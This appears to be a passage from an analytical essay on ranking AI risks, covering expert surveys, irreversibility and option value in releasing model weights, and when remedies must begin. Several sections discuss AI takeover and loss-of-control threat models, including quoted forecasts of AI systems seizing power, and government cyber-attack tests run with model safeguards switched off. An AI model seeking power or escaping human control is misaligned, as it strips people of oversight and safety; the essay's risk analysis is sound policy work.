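Wave 9 asked about AI as a whole, while the Delphi panel rated its risks one at a time. It is tempting to combine the Delphi figures into a single probability that something goes catastrophically wrong. Take the 18 risks at or above the 10% line, and suppose that each has exactly a 10% chance and that they are independent, so that one catastrophe makes the others neither more nor less likely. Each then has a 90% chance of not happening, which gives the 85% chance of at least one catastrophe mentioned earlier:

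$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 1 - 0.15 = 0.85$$

If all 18 catastrophes instead had the same cause, so that they happened together or not at all, each would still have a 10% chance, and the chance of at least one would also be 10%.

The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI development goes badly, perhaps because companies race and cut corners. Each of the 18 risks has a 46% chance of becoming a catastrophe if it does, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall (0.2 × 46% + 0.8 × 1%). At least one catastrophe is almost certain in the bad case and has about a 17% chance in the good case (1 − 0.99¹⁸), so the overall chance of at least one is about 33% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 17%).

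Wave 9 gives some reason to agree with Saeri and colleagues that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The median expert puts the chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For the same outcome by 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%. If the speed of progress makes that much difference to one kind of disaster, it probably affects many of the 18 risks together.

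But correlation doesn't remove the conflict with Wave 9. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so the Delphi panel's figures imply a chance of at least 21.5%, which is higher than Wave 9's 16%. This treats the panel as one person, although different experts rated different risks.

Correlation between the risks matters for a ranking mostly because it reduces the need to choose between them. Saeri and colleagues point out that protections applied to a model itself, such as better alignment or output filters, could reduce many of the risks at once. A funder who treats the 18 risks as separate projects could easily undervalue such work.

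### Five per cent or one in 15 million

AI Impacts tests how much wording matters. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that it randomly gives each researcher one of three versions of its question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One version asks how likely future AI advances are to cause such an outcome, another adds "within the next 100 years", and a third asks only about cases where humans fail to control advanced AI. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for each of the first two versions and 10% for the third. The third should not be higher, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. No individual was being inconsistent, since each saw only one version, but a difference between 5% and 10% in surveys like this one means very little.

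The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed members of the public. When people answered in percentages, their median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Another group answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. With eight billion people alive, the first median implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. AI extinction risk could therefore rank first or last by expected harm, depending on the answer format.

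Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that this undermines the 5%. Someone who believed the probability was tiny but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give similar or slightly higher answers than those who haven't. Both are good points, and as far as Grace knows, the lightning effect has been seen only once. Still, some researchers may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and an answer like that is too imprecise to multiply by other numbers with much confidence.

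What people imagine when they answer is also unclear. Grace says literal extinction may account for a small share of the 5%. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another asked how much control most people have over their lives even today.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven complained that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist, and called such vague ideas a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential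 risk is a concern, and that the subject "should definitely have at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of everything else. Grace saw the different concerns, taken together, as a reason for care.

Grace and Van Erven were arguing about different uses of the same number. Grace wanted to test the common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a median of 5% refutes it. Van Erven is right that the number is not much help with more detailed questions. A government that hears "5%" without an explanation of how extinction would happen can't tell whether to spend money on securing laboratories, regulating companies or studying how AI systems form goals.

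### The biggest worry and the most probable catastrophe

The UCL survey asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for predictions treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

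This result and AI Impacts' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad could both come from the same researchers. Imagine 100 researchers who all think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 95% chance that it will flood elections with fake videos. If all of them worry more about the videos, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and the UCL team would find nobody whose main worry was extinction. A person's biggest worry depends partly on how likely the harm is, but also on how soon it might come and whether they have already seen it happen, neither of which is part of expected harm.

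The UCL ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Existential risk was separate from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together, these five make up to 12%, which would be the largest category, although the true figure is probably lower because one answer could count in up to three categories. But O'Donovan and colleagues also grouped malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. Even on a generous count, existential risk is well behind worries about what people will do with AI. The survey shows that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, which is useful to anyone who claims to speak for the field, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is improbable.

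The Delphi study allows a more direct comparison because its experts both rated the severity of each risk and chose the three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues report that 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose power centralisation, both of which are also near the top for severity. (Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.) Overreliance on AI was eighth among the concerns but only 20th for severity. Experts could choose any risk, whatever their speciality, so part of the difference may come from non-specialists choosing the risks they had heard about most. A foundation would support work on overreliance if it funded the top ten concerns, but not if it funded the ten most severe risks.

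### Who answers

Most people who are sent a survey about AI don't respond. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment, and heard from 15% of them. The UCL team invited 99,516 and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share who started the survey. The final sample of 4,260 is about 4% of those invited. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, both surveys could overstate the field's concern.

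Some experts also choose not to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the AI Impacts questions and declined because many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because it came from strangers, and noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

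Grace gives good reasons to doubt that activists produced the 5% median. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in disgust partway through. More importantly, the median was still 5% among researchers who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey to campaign about it. We can't tell from this what people like Dietterich would have answered, but it would take a great many of them to bring the median close to zero.

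Few people make a career of reducing a risk they consider negligible, so the 59 safety leaders were almost certain to give a high figure. Their question was also broader than the AI Impacts one because it covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, but that probably explains little of the gap between their 25% and the AI Impacts figure of 5%. In Wave 9, with rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100, and 15% for a disaster of that size from any cause. Adding the other causes raised that figure by only half, while the gap between the two surveys is fivefold. The rest of the gap must come mostly from who answered, and perhaps from the 28 months of AI progress between the surveys. The leaders also disagreed with one another, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and the mean was 34%.

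Selection affected the 2022 tournament as well. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. This could mean that the movement made those experts too worried, or that people who studied the evidence and found it alarming then joined the movement.

### Disagreement about AI itself

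Panels with different members give different averages only because people disagree, and some of that disagreement is about facts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The clearest example is the tournament, where experts and superforecasters answered the same question about extinction from AI by 2100. After months of access to each other's arguments, the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters' median.

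According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a 2025 check of 38 shorter-term questions from the tournament's 172 found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

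The rest of the check doesn't suggest that the experts are also right about extinction. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts had also expected faster progress in green technology, where they were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts may have done better on AI simply because they expect new technology to arrive quickly. The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk.

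The tournament superforecasters' misses on AI make their 0.38% forecast of extinction risk less reliable. When they assumed that AI able to match humans or transform the economy would arrive by 2070, their forecasts of that risk more than quadrupled, so the 0.38% rested partly on an expectation of slow progress. They also stopped updating it in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. That makes it a poor choice today as the sober alternative to expert alarm. For the same reason, the rapid-progress figures from Wave 9 deserve more weight than the slow-progress ones.

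In Wave 9, superforecasters gave a 70% chance to an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, while experts gave it 62%. In the tournament, the big gap between the two groups was over extinction. This suggests they disagree more about how bad AI disasters could get than about whether AI will cause them.

In their written reasons for Wave 9, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the threshold of killing 10% of humanity, which may help explain why their probabilities differ. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one reached that scale. If they are right, the probability of the worst outcomes should be far lower than the probability of a bad accident. The two probabilities could be much closer if the first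 serious failure leaves no chance to respond, or if governments fail to act on earlier disasters. None of the panels has asked directly how likely governments are to respond in time, and an answer would probably explain more of the gap between experts and superforecasters than another estimate of extinction risk would.

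## What makes a harm irreversible, and why that counts for more

Forecasters who expect smaller AI disasters to prompt protective rules assume that people will still be able to respond after the first one. That depends on whether the harm is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it, or that doing so would be too expensive or slow to be realistic. Most people would pay more to avoid an irreversible harm than a reversible one. Some of that extra payment has a precise economic justification, and some rests on more disputed ideas about what humanity could lose.

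### Three senses of "irreversible"

In the plainest sense, a harm is irreversible when nobody can bring back what was there before. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of Yellowstone's geysers. Drilling there for geothermal energy would lower the underground pressure until the eruptions stopped, and no technology could restart them. Deaths and extinctions are irreversible in the same way.

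A harm can also be irreversible in practice because repairing it would take too long or cost too much. An old forest may grow back after loggers clear it, but that can take centuries. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) suggests that such irreversibility is a matter of degree, and that we should ask how much it would cost to reverse a harm rather than whether it can be reversed.

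Other harms destroy people's ability to correct them. An election might be enough to restore democracy after a coup, but it can't be held if everyone who wants one has lost the power to call it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) includes among existential catastrophes some futures in which humanity survives and grows rich but ends up "irremediably" flawed, meaning that it cannot feasibly put things right later.

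One objection is that everything is irreversible because time runs only one way, and Sunstein accepts that this is true in a sense. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis never gets that afternoon back. Fisher and Krutilla reply that although people can't undo a decision, they can often repair its consequences. A manufacturer that makes too much this month can make less next month. Congress can protect Yellowstone and later repeal the law to start drilling, but it can't bring back the geysers once drilling has destroyed them.

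Whether a harm is irreversible also depends on whose loss we are considering. Fisher and Krutilla note that the death of one animal causes little general concern as long as the species can still reproduce, but losing the last breeding pair matters much more. Similarly, a country could recover from an AI disaster that is irreversible for its victims.

### What it is worth to keep an option open

The economic argument comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from Claude Henry, who published a similar analysis the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging when nobody yet knows how valuable the forest will be. If planners log now and later learn it was worth more standing, they cannot undo the mistake, but if they wait, they can still log next year. Waiting therefore has a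 value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this option value or, as in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, quasi-option value.

The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. Suppose publishing now would bring a benefit of 10, but with a 10% chance of also causing a harm of 100. If the company waits a year, it will learn whether publishing is safe, but the benefit will fall by 2.

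| Choice | If safe (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −90 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now, if the company could recall the weights | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |

Publishing now is no better than never publishing, and waiting is better than either. Publishing now would be the best choice in the last row, where the company notices the harm early, recalls the model and ends up with a net loss of only 5.

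A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. It could therefore make sense to offer a model as an online service today and wait a year before publishing its weights, even though the model has the same dangers either way.

The example also shows how much irreversibility changes the risk worth taking. If *p* is the chance of harm, publishing now is worth 10 − 100*p* and waiting is worth 8 × (1 − *p*), so waiting is better if *p* is above about 2%. If the company could recall the weights, publishing now would be worth 10 − 15*p*, and waiting would be better only if *p* was above about 29%.

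None of this requires the company to be timid. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value does not depend on an aversion to risk. It arises because choosing after you learn the facts is, on average, at least as good as choosing before. Let *R* be the value of publishing in a year's time, which is 8 if the model is safe and −92 if it is harmful. Not publishing is worth 0, so:

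$$\text{option value} = E[\max(R, 0)] - \max(E[R], 0)$$

*E* means the probability-weighted average. The first term is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. The second is zero because publishing without learning anything has an average value of −2, so the company would do better not to publish. The option value is therefore 7.2.

Fisher points out that the option to postpone is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A company that waited a year and did no testing would gain nothing. If its tests caught only half of all harmful models and never rejected a safe one, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.05 × 92 = 2.6. That is still better than publishing now, but much worse than the 7.2 it would be worth with perfect tests. Anyone who proposes a delay should be able to say what people will learn from it.

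Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the argument for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. The paper's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. Releasing a model's weights raises a similar problem, because a company can test how its model answers dangerous questions but can't fully predict what thousands of strangers will do with modified copies. Giving the weights to a small group of vetted researchers first would provide some of that information at less risk, as long as nobody leaked them.

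### Sunstein's precautionary principle

Sunstein, a legal scholar, turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a loss would be irreversible and regulators are unsure how likely or how large it is, they should be willing to spend money now, or accept precautions that make life less convenient, to keep the ability to prevent it later.

Keeping options open sometimes means acting early. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for better climate science may lose the chance to prevent the damage cheaply. For model weights, keeping options open means holding off on release.

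Sunstein also explains why irreversibility alone does not justify special precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it doesn't call for a special policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, calls for precautions against "serious or irreversible damage", which is too broad if it covers trivial losses. On one interpretation Sunstein discusses, irreversibility matters only because a harm that lasts longer is more severe.

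If so, a ranking can easily count irreversibility twice. A severity estimate that covers every year of a permanent harm already includes its permanence, so multiplying it by an extra factor for irreversibility would be a mistake. The invented country may have made this mistake when it gave deaths from loss of control more than double weight because nobody could undo the disaster. Deaths from a dosing error are just as permanent. The extra weight makes sense only if losing control would also deprive the survivors of something, such as the ability to govern themselves.

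Some losses also seem special because the thing lost was unique and money is the wrong measure of its value. Sunstein argues that this is what people mean when they mourn an extinct species, although they need not think its value was infinite. His argument suggests reporting the loss of a culture or a political freedom separately instead of converting it into dollars, though it doesn't determine how much a government should spend.

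### Six hard cases

AI could cause or contribute to all of the harms below. They differ in what people could restore and how long that would take. The time periods are rough estimates.

| Harm | What nobody can restore | What people can restore, and when | Does it destroy the ability to correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | Control over the copies | Safety, once defences catch up: months to decades | Not by itself |
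| Stolen personal data | Secrecy of medical records or private photos | Security of passwords and bank cards: days | No |
| Rigged election | The years of government that voters didn't choose | Elected government: months if a court orders a new vote, or about five years at the next election | Only if the winner can rig the next one |
| Mass unemployment | Lost years of people's careers | Incomes: months, with government support. Jobs: years, or never if AI does the work for less | Not usually |
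| Entrenched authoritarian rule | The lives of its victims | Political freedom: decades, if the regime falls | Yes, while it lasts |
| Human extinction | Humanity | Nothing | Yes, for ever |

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* separates two things that make an effect reversible: how far it would fade by default, and how far people could reverse it if they tried. The theft of card numbers is reversible in both ways, because cards expire and banks can cancel them sooner. A model whose weights have been published, however, remains as capable as it was on release, and gets cheaper to run as computers improve. Its advantage over defenders may fade, for example once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Publication is therefore irreversible, but the resulting harms may or may not be, since a bank can repay the victims of a scam, while deaths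 in an epidemic that the model helped someone start are permanent.

Whether a rigged election can be reversed depends more on the country's institutions than on the size of the fraud. Independent judges might overturn the result within months, but a winner who has already replaced the judges could stay in power for decades.

Unemployment is harder to classify because an economy can recover while many of its workers do not. A 58-year-old who loses a job to AI may never work again, even if employment is back to normal five years later. Mass unemployment is expensive for a society to reverse but usually not permanent. It would be more serious if people without jobs also lost the political influence they need to demand help.

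Entrenched authoritarian rule is hard to classify as irreversible because nobody can observe that something is permanent. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as "endurable" for humanity, which could eventually recover, although it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. Past dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused orders, rivals staged coups or rulers died without a successor. AI systems that took over surveillance and policing could make some of those endings less likely. If a regime has a 20% chance of falling in each decade, its chance of lasting a century is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If AI reduces the chance of falling to 2% a decade, the chance of lasting a century rises to about 82%. To judge whether a takeover would be irreversible, a forecaster needs to estimate the regime's chance of falling in each decade, and even a small change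 in that figure can greatly change how long the regime is likely to last.

Extinction is irreversible in every sense, but people disagree about how much worse this makes it than a disaster with survivors. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he saw a far bigger one between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants could live for a very long time. Bostrom estimates that if Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ lives, over a million times as many as the eight billion people alive now.

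If those future lives count fully, even a tiny probability of extinction outranks almost everything else. People who think that failing to create a life harms nobody will reject the calculation. Bostrom acknowledges that population ethics is contentious and offers another argument that relies on it less. He argues that humanity doesn't yet know which futures would be best, so it has good reason to preserve its ability to find out and change course. This resembles Arrow and Fisher's argument for the redwoods, applied to civilisation as a whole. It supports giving extra weight to extinction and permanent dictatorship, but doesn't establish how much.

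### When caution is irreversible too

Delay can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein gives the example of an Alaskan oil project that starts five years late, where nobody can recover the lost use of the oil during those years. Delaying AI could lead to the loss of lives. If an AI system would have helped researchers find a cancer drug a year earlier, the deaths that the drug would have prevented in that year are as irreversible as deaths in an AI disaster.

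This is a good reason to count the victims of delay, and the calculation for model weights can include them. Let each unit stand for 1,000 lives. Waiting a year then leads to 2,000 deaths if the model is safe, while publishing now has a 10% chance of killing 100,000 people, so waiting saves more lives on average. If the chance of harm were only 1%, publishing now would be worth 9 units and waiting 7.92, so waiting would lead to about 1,080 more deaths on average. A regulator who always treated waiting as the safe choice would sometimes choose the deadlier option. Some of the deaths from waiting may also be avoidable, because medical researchers could use the model through an online service while its weights stayed private.

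Precaution can also lock in a bad arrangement. Sunstein warns that there are often "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". For example, cutting fossil fuel use may increase dependence on nuclear power, which has long-lasting risks of its own. If, for safety reasons, a government lets only three companies build advanced AI, those companies might be powerful enough after ten years to block any change to the law. An international body strong enough to stop dangerous AI development could also stop AI development permanently. Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and lists a stable global regime that blocks further technological change as one possible cause.

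The best reply to the lock-in objection is to make precautions reversible too, for instance by passing laws that expire unless legislators renew them. This works only if legislators remain independent of the companies that benefit from the law. The objection is therefore serious against permanent bans and exclusive licences, but weak against a single company's one-year delay, which ends by itself.

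### What the expert panels leave out

None of the main expert panels asked for a separate rating of irreversibility. AI Impacts made it part of the outcome by asking about extinction or "similarly permanent" disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute defined its Wave 9 event only by deaths and dollars. The Delphi scale treats permanence inconsistently. Its column for democratic norms puts authoritarian lock-in one level above an authoritarian takeover, and permanence is the main difference between them. But in its money columns, a $100 billion loss is catastrophic whether the economy recovers within two years or never does.

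The five-year horizon also leaves out later losses. Suppose that one AI disaster costs $120 billion in 2029 and nothing afterwards, while another costs $60 billion every year from 2029 on. By the end of 2030 both have cost $120 billion, so an expert who counted only losses up to then would rate them equally. By the end of 2048 the second has cost $1.2 trillion, ten times as much as the first.

An extra question could fix much of this: if the catastrophe happened, how likely is it that people could not recover within, say, 50 years? The answers might change the ranking. Suppose the Delphi experts thought 10% of the catastrophes from dangerous capabilities would be irreversible by that definition, and 50% of those from power centralisation. The chance of an irreversible catastrophe would then be about 2% for dangerous capabilities (10% of 21.5%) and 9% for power centralisation (50% of 18%).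 The 10% and 50% are invented, because nobody has asked the experts this question.

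## When a harm arrives and when work on it must begin

The invented country had only six months left to start work on loss of control, although the harm was ten years away. Calculating such a deadline takes one subtraction, but estimating when a harm will arrive is hard. For advanced AI, well-informed people give dates that are decades apart.

### The latest useful start

The last date on which work can begin and still finish in time is:

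$$\text{latest useful start} = \text{expected arrival of the harm} - \text{time the remedy takes}$$

Suppose a new kind of AI-enabled fraud will become possible in January 2028, and banks can block it with a software update that takes six months. They can wait until July 2027 to start. Suppose also that in January 2034 AI systems will be able to run weapons factories without human workers, and that the only protection is an international inspectorate that takes ten years to negotiate, staff and equip. Work on the inspectorate had to begin in January 2024. If governments start in December 2026, they will finish almost three years late. Work on the inspectorate is more urgent, even though the fraud will arrive six years sooner.

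A remedy that misses the date can still be worthwhile. If the danger continues after 2034, an inspectorate that is ready at the end of 2036 still prevents the harm that would have happened from then on. It is useless only against a disaster that happens once, before the inspectors are ready. Governments can also try to catch up by speeding up the remedy, perhaps by expanding an existing agency, or by delaying the harm, which is the aim of proposals to slow down AI development.

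A single expected date hides a lot of uncertainty. If the date is a median forecast, a planner who starts at the last moment has a 50% chance of finishing too late. A more cautious planner chooses an acceptable chance of being late and counts back from the matching date. Suppose forecasters give a harm a 10% chance of arriving by 2032 and a 50% chance by 2040, and the remedy takes five years. Counting back from the median means starting in 2035, while counting back from the 10% date means starting in 2027. For an irreversible harm, the earlier date is usually the better guide. The remedy may also take longer than planned, which is another reason to start early.

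### How the time horizon changes a ranking

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 risks, from pollution to armed conflict, by how severe survey respondents thought each would be over two years and over ten. The respondents work in government, business, academia and other fields, and few are likely to be AI specialists.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
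|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, trade restrictions and similar) | 1 | 19 |

Like biodiversity loss, AI ranks near the bottom of the short-term list and near the top of the long-term one. The World Economic Forum infers that respondents either see AI harms as fairly distant or count them under more immediate risks, such as misinformation and armed conflict. The second explanation can't account for the whole change, because misinformation is also on the ten-year list, in fourth place, and anyone who counted AI harms under it could have done so both times. Respondents' sense that AI harms are distant probably explains much of the difference.

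Respondents also seem to have pictured the world around 2036 instead of adding up ten years of harm. If they had added it up, no risk could have been rated less severe over the longer period than over the shorter one, but geoeconomic confrontation was.

When respondents to the same survey chose the single biggest risk for 2026, AI came eighth, with 4% of the votes. This is consistent with its 30th place over two years because the questions were different. When people can name only one risk, a small, very worried minority can push a risk up the list even if everyone else thinks it is minor.

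Neither column shows which risks are urgent, because the survey had no question about how long any remedy would take. AI ranks close to last in the two-year column, but if protection against the AI harms of 2036 takes eight years to build, work on it must begin in 2028, when the two-year period ends.

### How quickly a horizon can shorten

The expected date of a harm can also change faster than the plans for dealing with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced AI models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, a model took over AISI's small, weakly defended company network for the first time. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at an attack that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI could not say at the time whether the model would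 succeed against well-defended systems.

AISI's next ranges were harder, and the hardest had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had broken into this range in every completed run. The institute's chief executive wrote that they had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". The newer model's tests ran from 10 to 13 November, about seven months after the first success against the weak network.

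The result overstates what an attacker could do with a public model today. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra initial access. The result is better evidence of how fast things are changing, because the April range had no active defenders either. The people who built the test knew as much about these models' hacking abilities as almost anyone outside the companies, yet they misjudged how long the test would last.

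AISI has also had to revise its estimate of the trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested exceeded both trends. The figures for the longest tasks are uncertain because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

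A change like that can leave a planner with no time to spare. Suppose that attackers will be able to shut down a power grid once models can handle tasks 32 times as long as they can now, which is five doublings away. Replacing the grid's old control equipment takes 24 months. At eight months per doubling, the danger is 40 months away, so the operators can wait 16 months before starting. At 4.7 months per doubling, it is 23.5 months away, and they needed to start two weeks ago.

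Criminals may not get the most capable models straight away, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. The lag gives defenders some time between a laboratory's first warning and widespread misuse. But AISI (2026) found that the lag had become shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, and it doesn't know whether open models will match the most recent jumps as quickly. A hospital that needs a year to rebuild its computer systems therefore can't safely wait for a laboratory to demonstrate an attack before it starts.

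### When advanced AI might arrive

Many of the worst harms would require more capable AI than exists today, so estimates of when they might arrive depend on forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of Wave 8 of its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

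The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%).

Those dates are a poor guide to when serious harm could begin, because an AI system doesn't need to outperform accountants and architects to attack a hospital. The panel evidently agrees. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert thought a major AI-driven disaster was more likely than not by 2050, while these figures put the chance of AGI by then at only 40%.

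The Wave 8 panel was also too cautious about the near future. It forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In AISI's cyber tests, one model completed all six of the tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt. This suggests that even 2028 was too late, although six tasks is a small sample and cyber tasks are only one kind of software work. Forecasters who were surprised within three weeks may well be putting too little probability on the next few years.

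Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster progress. On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him explaining that in a takeover, AI systems would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week after the lecture, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if developers don't slow down.

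These forecasts lead to very different start dates, even for the same remedy:

| Forecast | Date to count back from | Latest start, one-year remedy | Latest start, ten-year remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 8 experts: 50% chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2049 | 2040 |
| Wave 8 experts: 25% chance, on the same assumption | 2039 | 2038 | 2029 |
| Christiano: one-in-three chance, if developers don't slow down | November 2027 | November 2026 | November 2017 |

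The disagreement is wider than the table suggests, because Christiano's superintelligence is a more powerful system than the panel's AGI. The panel is more sceptical and has the advantage of combining many people's judgements, but Christiano has six more months of evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence of rapid progress but weaker evidence about takeover, which would also require AI systems to seek power and defeat people trying to stop them.

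Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in this way. But their evidence dates from before December 2025, and such statements go out of date quickly. Researchers' personal forecasts change too. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how prominent researchers' median dates moved between 2023 and 2026, and is worth consulting before relying on anyone's latest forecast.

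A government can act without deciding which forecast is right. If it gives Christiano a one-in-five chance of being right, and otherwise rules out superintelligence within a year, the chance of superintelligence within a year is about 7% (0.2 × 1/3). That is high enough to justify starting any cheap one-year remedy immediately. The case for immediately starting expensive measures that would take ten years is weaker, because on Christiano's forecast they would probably arrive too late, and on the panel's forecast there is still a little time to design them well.

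Christiano's own proposal also depends on when work must begin. He thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing their models or methods, and that fixing it would take months, possibly 6 to 12. If superintelligence could be a year away, that work would need to start now. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He was speaking as a private citizen, and admitted that few people share this view.

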